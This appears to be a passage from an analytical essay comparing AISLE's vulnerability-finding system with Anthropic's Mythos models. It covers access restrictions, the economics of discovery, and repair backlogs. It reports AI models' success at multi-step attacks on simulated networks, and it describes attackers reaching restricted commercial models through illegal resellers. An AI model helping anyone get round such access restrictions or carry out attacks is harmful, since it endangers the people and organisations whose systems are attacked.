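Fort answers that AISLE keeps finding flaws in code that Mythos has already searched. He cites curl, and AISLE also reported three vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan. These are real results, but any good second search may find something that the first one missed. In a later comment, Fort wrote that Mythos was not significantly better at finding zero-days than much cheaper models "purposefully finetuned for the task" and placed in a great search system. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular job, so Fort was allowing that part of the advantage comes from a better model, which is a weaker claim than the one he made in April.

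AISLE sells search systems, so it had a commercial reason to argue that customers don't need Mythos. Fort signs his posts as the company's founder, which lets readers take that interest into account. The interest is harder to see when other people repeat the claim. The security writer Bruce Schneier cited the study in a blog post, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), saying AISLE had used older, cheaper models to replicate the vulnerabilities Anthropic found. That goes well beyond the study, which covered two of them and gave the models the relevant code.

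Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, but this is unconfirmed. A critic of the study, citing LinkedIn, wrote that Schneier "apparently" has an official role. ai-era's *AISLE*, an entry in an anonymous wiki, says the company's homepage carries an endorsement from him, which would not by itself make him an adviser. Schneier's post mentions no connection to the company. Neither does Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay he wrote with David Lie. The essay cites AISLE again but also warns that models good at finding real bugs tend to invent flaws in patched code.

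### Newer models

Fort's experiments used models available in April 2026, and models have been improving quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February that the length of security tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed AISI's projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

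AISI's tests on simulated company networks give some idea of how much difference a new model makes. On a network that takes 32 steps to compromise, Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that GPT-5.5, which is publicly available, soon reached a similar level.

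The next generation of models brought another large jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the even harder challenges, rated Elite. In a separate test of carrying out an attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

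These results make it harder to argue that the model plays only a minor part. But most of them come from tests of complete attacks. A model can improve at those by planning better or recovering from mistakes, without getting much better at spotting flaws in source code. None of the tests included AISLE's system or a cheap model inside a strong system. Better models may also need less of a system around them. Schneier noted in April that the new models could do more from a single prompt, without the elaborate setups that earlier models required.

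Cheap models have been improving too. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones on security tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

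## What the founders argue about access, cost and defence

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. As Vlček recounts in *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI*, the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and checking every user's nationality in real time was impractical. About three weeks before the shutdown, Fort had warned officials from NATO's member states that if their cyberdefences depended on a single US company, one government directive could take them away.

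### Who should have the tools

Fort argues that software gets safer when its maintainers have the tools that find flaws, and he objects to keeping those tools within one company or coalition. The coalition is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has let selected companies and open-source groups use Mythos since April 2026. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, written soon after the shutdown, Fort accepts that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general, but claims that AISLE matches it at finding zero-days, the ability he considers defenders to depend on. Besides CVE counts, he cites a ranking by UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative that put AISLE first in three of eight categories. That ranking is based on public CVE data, so it has the same weaknesses as the counts.

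Fort compares software to a castle wall with loose bricks. An attacker may have to combine several flaws to get in, and a defender who repairs any one of them stops the attack without having to understand it. Suppose defenders have a 30% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, independently of the others. An attack that needs three particular flaws then has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of working. But an attack that needs only one flaw has a 70% chance, and some of the worst flaws in history could be exploited on their own. Heartbleed, which exposed the memory of servers running OpenSSL in 2014, came from a single missing check.

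In May 2026 Anthropic was still keeping Mythos-class models out of general release because safeguards had not kept pace with the models' capabilities, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Anthropic also expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon, in which case restricting access can only delay the spread of these capabilities.

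In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, an interview published while she was still at AISLE, Baloo opposes restricting access to these models because defenders need the same skills and are usually short of time, people and tools. She acknowledges that a capable model makes years of expertise available to anyone. Elite state hackers gain little from it, but many less skilled people could carry out sophisticated attacks, and access controls make that slower and more expensive. In the 1990s, she says, export controls on encryption mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect, since encryption mostly protects its user, while a tool that finds flaws also helps people attack others.

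Anthropic's response to the June order weakens the case for restriction. According to Vlček, the company said other widely available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do work similar to what had worried the government.

Anthropic has since widened access. Todd reported in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that the company had merged Glasswing and its programme for vetted security professionals into three tiers. The next day, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered open-source projects free scans by the company's strongest models. Eligible maintainers can also apply for six months of its Claude Ultra subscription.

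These offers address much of Fort's objection, but Anthropic still decides who gets them. Under the rules in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the free scans are for established, critical projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. A small project struggling with its existing reports would probably not qualify.

Attackers use open models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers combined automated hacking tools, originally designed for security testing, with "cheap, capable open models" or with commercial models reached through illegal resellers. Their attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but relied on familiar weaknesses. Keeping the best zero-day finder private would therefore have done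 little to stop them, and the resellers let some of them get around restrictions on commercial models.

The NCSC's findings are still awkward for Fort, because AISLE advertises open models, which anyone can download, as an advantage for defenders. In *Hunting for Zero Days with AI*, a conference talk in May, Fort (2026) discussed what happens when a powerful hacking tool becomes cheap and accessible to everyone. Baloo calls open models "unquestionably both" an insurance policy for defenders and a gift to attackers. She advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries already have capable models, and the NCSC's evidence supports that assumption.

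### Whether discovery is becoming a commodity

In April, Fort said that detecting the FreeBSD flaw was already a commodity, because every model he tried could do it when shown the right function. Three months later, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlček argued that discovery is not becoming a commodity. Both can be right, because Vlček's argument is about a different kind of flaw, the rare one that only one party knows. He accepts that shallow discovery has lost most of its value, especially in code that nobody has examined seriously.

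Finding shallow vulnerabilities has become easy. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. It took him six hours, and the flaw received a CVE. He had deliberately avoided software as heavily studied as Linux.

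Vlček argues that people who search for flaws with the same few public models will find the same ones. Those flaws are worth almost nothing to an attacker because defenders fix them within days. A company that searches this way finds the same flaws as its attackers at the same time, which he calls a tie, not a defence. He says the valuable flaws are the ones that generic prompts miss, and cites as evidence the prices that brokers pay for exploits. By his figures, the top price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now between $7 million and $9 million.

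Those prices are poor evidence of what it costs to find a flaw. The highest is for a working chain of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without its owner doing anything. The buyer is paying for several flaws and for the skilled work of combining them to get past the phone's protections. If phones have become harder to attack, the price of a chain could rise even while each flaw became cheaper to find. Fort says AISLE doesn't build the kind of chain that brokers are pricing.

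The evidence on how long a discovery stays exclusive is better. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders were increasingly discovering the same bugs. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut the time it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 for others. The overlap in discoveries fits Vlček's account of shallow flaws, but it also suggests that a rare find may not stay rare for long. He partly accepts this, saying that every better model turns some hard flaws into easy ones and exposes new hard ones. He also says, citing AISLE's own comparisons, that different analysis systems find sets of flaws that barely overlap, but he gives no numbers.

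AISLE promises strong results from models that anyone, including attackers, can download. By Vlček's reasoning, the model alone would therefore leave attackers and defenders even. Any advantage has to come from AISLE's search system and staff, and it will last only until others build something as good.

Flaws also cost money to prove, prioritise and fix after they are found. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) includes these costs in its analysis of the economics of AI bug-finding.

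### Fast repair and checks before release

AISLE started with the idea of repairing software flaws. In September, Baloo told the podcaster Josh Bressers that she had urged Fort not to build another scanner, because security chiefs already had a backlog of flaws they couldn't fix. Fort built one anyway. According to the transcript in Bressers (2026), *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, the scanner found so many flaws that other tools had missed that she was frightened.

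Vlček says that AI has so far favoured attackers and that fast repair can reverse this. AISLE was more confident in *Accelerating to Zero*, where it promised that its system "will finally shift the advantage to defenders". Baloo told Help Net Security that attackers have the momentum now, but that she expects defenders to gain more over five years if they use AI to fix flaws faster. The figure she has reported to company boards since 2012 is the average time taken to respond to vulnerabilities and incidents.

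AISLE PRO checks each proposed code change, so flaws can be fixed before release, when repair is fastest. No user has the faulty version yet, so the project doesn't need to arrange a coordinated disclosure or persuade anyone to install an update. The programmer also still remembers how the change was meant to work. AISLE found six flaws in unreleased OpenSSL code, which shows that this approach can work on a demanding project.

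False positives are also easier to handle at this stage. Suppose a project receives 200 safe changes a month and the checker wrongly flags 5% of them. The programmers get ten false alarms, compared with 500 in the earlier example of scanning a whole program, and each is about code that somebody is already reviewing. But checking changes doesn't find old flaws, like the one that had been in Samba for 13 years, and a checker that reads only the changed lines may miss a flaw that depends on code elsewhere.

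For flaws already in released software, repair has lagged far behind discovery. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported an analysis of Anthropic's public records by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculated that the total had grown by almost 12,000 since early September, and the number of fixes by 15.

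Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 5,087 findings reported to maintainers and 629 with a published fix. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported. Cornelißen also noted that the public figures exclude flaws Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

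Even 12% is low. Some reports were recent, but Anthropic said in November that some high- and critical-severity reports it had sent to projects more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It gave those projects another 30 days.

Writing patches faster would solve only part of this, because much of the delay comes before anyone starts a repair. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. AISLE also has a backlog. Vlček wrote that its system had found thousands of further validated vulnerabilities that were still waiting for a patch or a CVE.

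Companies that repair their own code seem to do better. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Vlček's claim is more plausible for AISLE's paying customers than for volunteers because, like these companies, the customers can assign their own staff to approve and install a fix.

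Checking reports carefully before sending them may help volunteers more. Cornelißen says 80% of the 120 flaws reported by his small service now have fixes, and that the service verifies each flaw before a maintainer sees it. The sample is small, and he is describing his own work.

The NCSC's evidence also supports AISLE's original focus on repair. If attackers are succeeding with known weaknesses, many organisations would gain more from installing existing fixes quickly than from learning about more zero-days.

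### Models that customers run themselves

Vlček argues that once a company relies on an AI model to find and fix flaws in its software, access to that model becomes part of its security. A provider can withdraw the model, raise the price or change the terms. Fable 5's terms also required Anthropic to retain prompts and outputs for safety monitoring, so a customer's code and details of its defences could end up in Anthropic's records. Vlček added a legal risk in *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API*, which was online the day before the June shutdown. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from an American cloud company even when its servers are abroad.

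Vlček also makes a financial case. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and he cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. Customers who have to ration tokens will drop the least promising leads first, although those leads may point to serious flaws. If customers run the AI on their own machines, he says, the cost of each extra token falls towards zero.

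That is true only after the customer has bought the machines, and only while they have spare capacity. Fort's April experiments also weaken the argument, because their model fees totalled less than $100, and few companies would buy hardware to avoid such a small bill. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* promotes a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, as something customers can run themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and, even at four bits per parameter, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server's graphics card has.

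The case for control is also hard to reconcile with Fort's claim that the system matters more than the model. If a good system can work with many models, a customer who loses one should be able to switch to another. Vlček replies that changing the model can alter how the whole system behaves, but that would mean the model matters a great deal. Contracts with several providers would protect many companies against another shutdown. Vlček's case is much stronger for an organisation that cannot let its code leave its network, because those contracts wouldn't help it.

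Running a model locally doesn't make it trustworthy either, and AISLE itself warned in July that someone may have tampered with a downloaded model.

Vlček had a commercial interest in the argument. AISLE was selling "sovereign AI security" at the time, and his post on control ends by inviting readers to talk to the company about it. Cohere now sells both the security product and language models for private use. A customer that hosts them itself can keep working if Cohere cuts off its online services, but still depends on Cohere for new versions and support.
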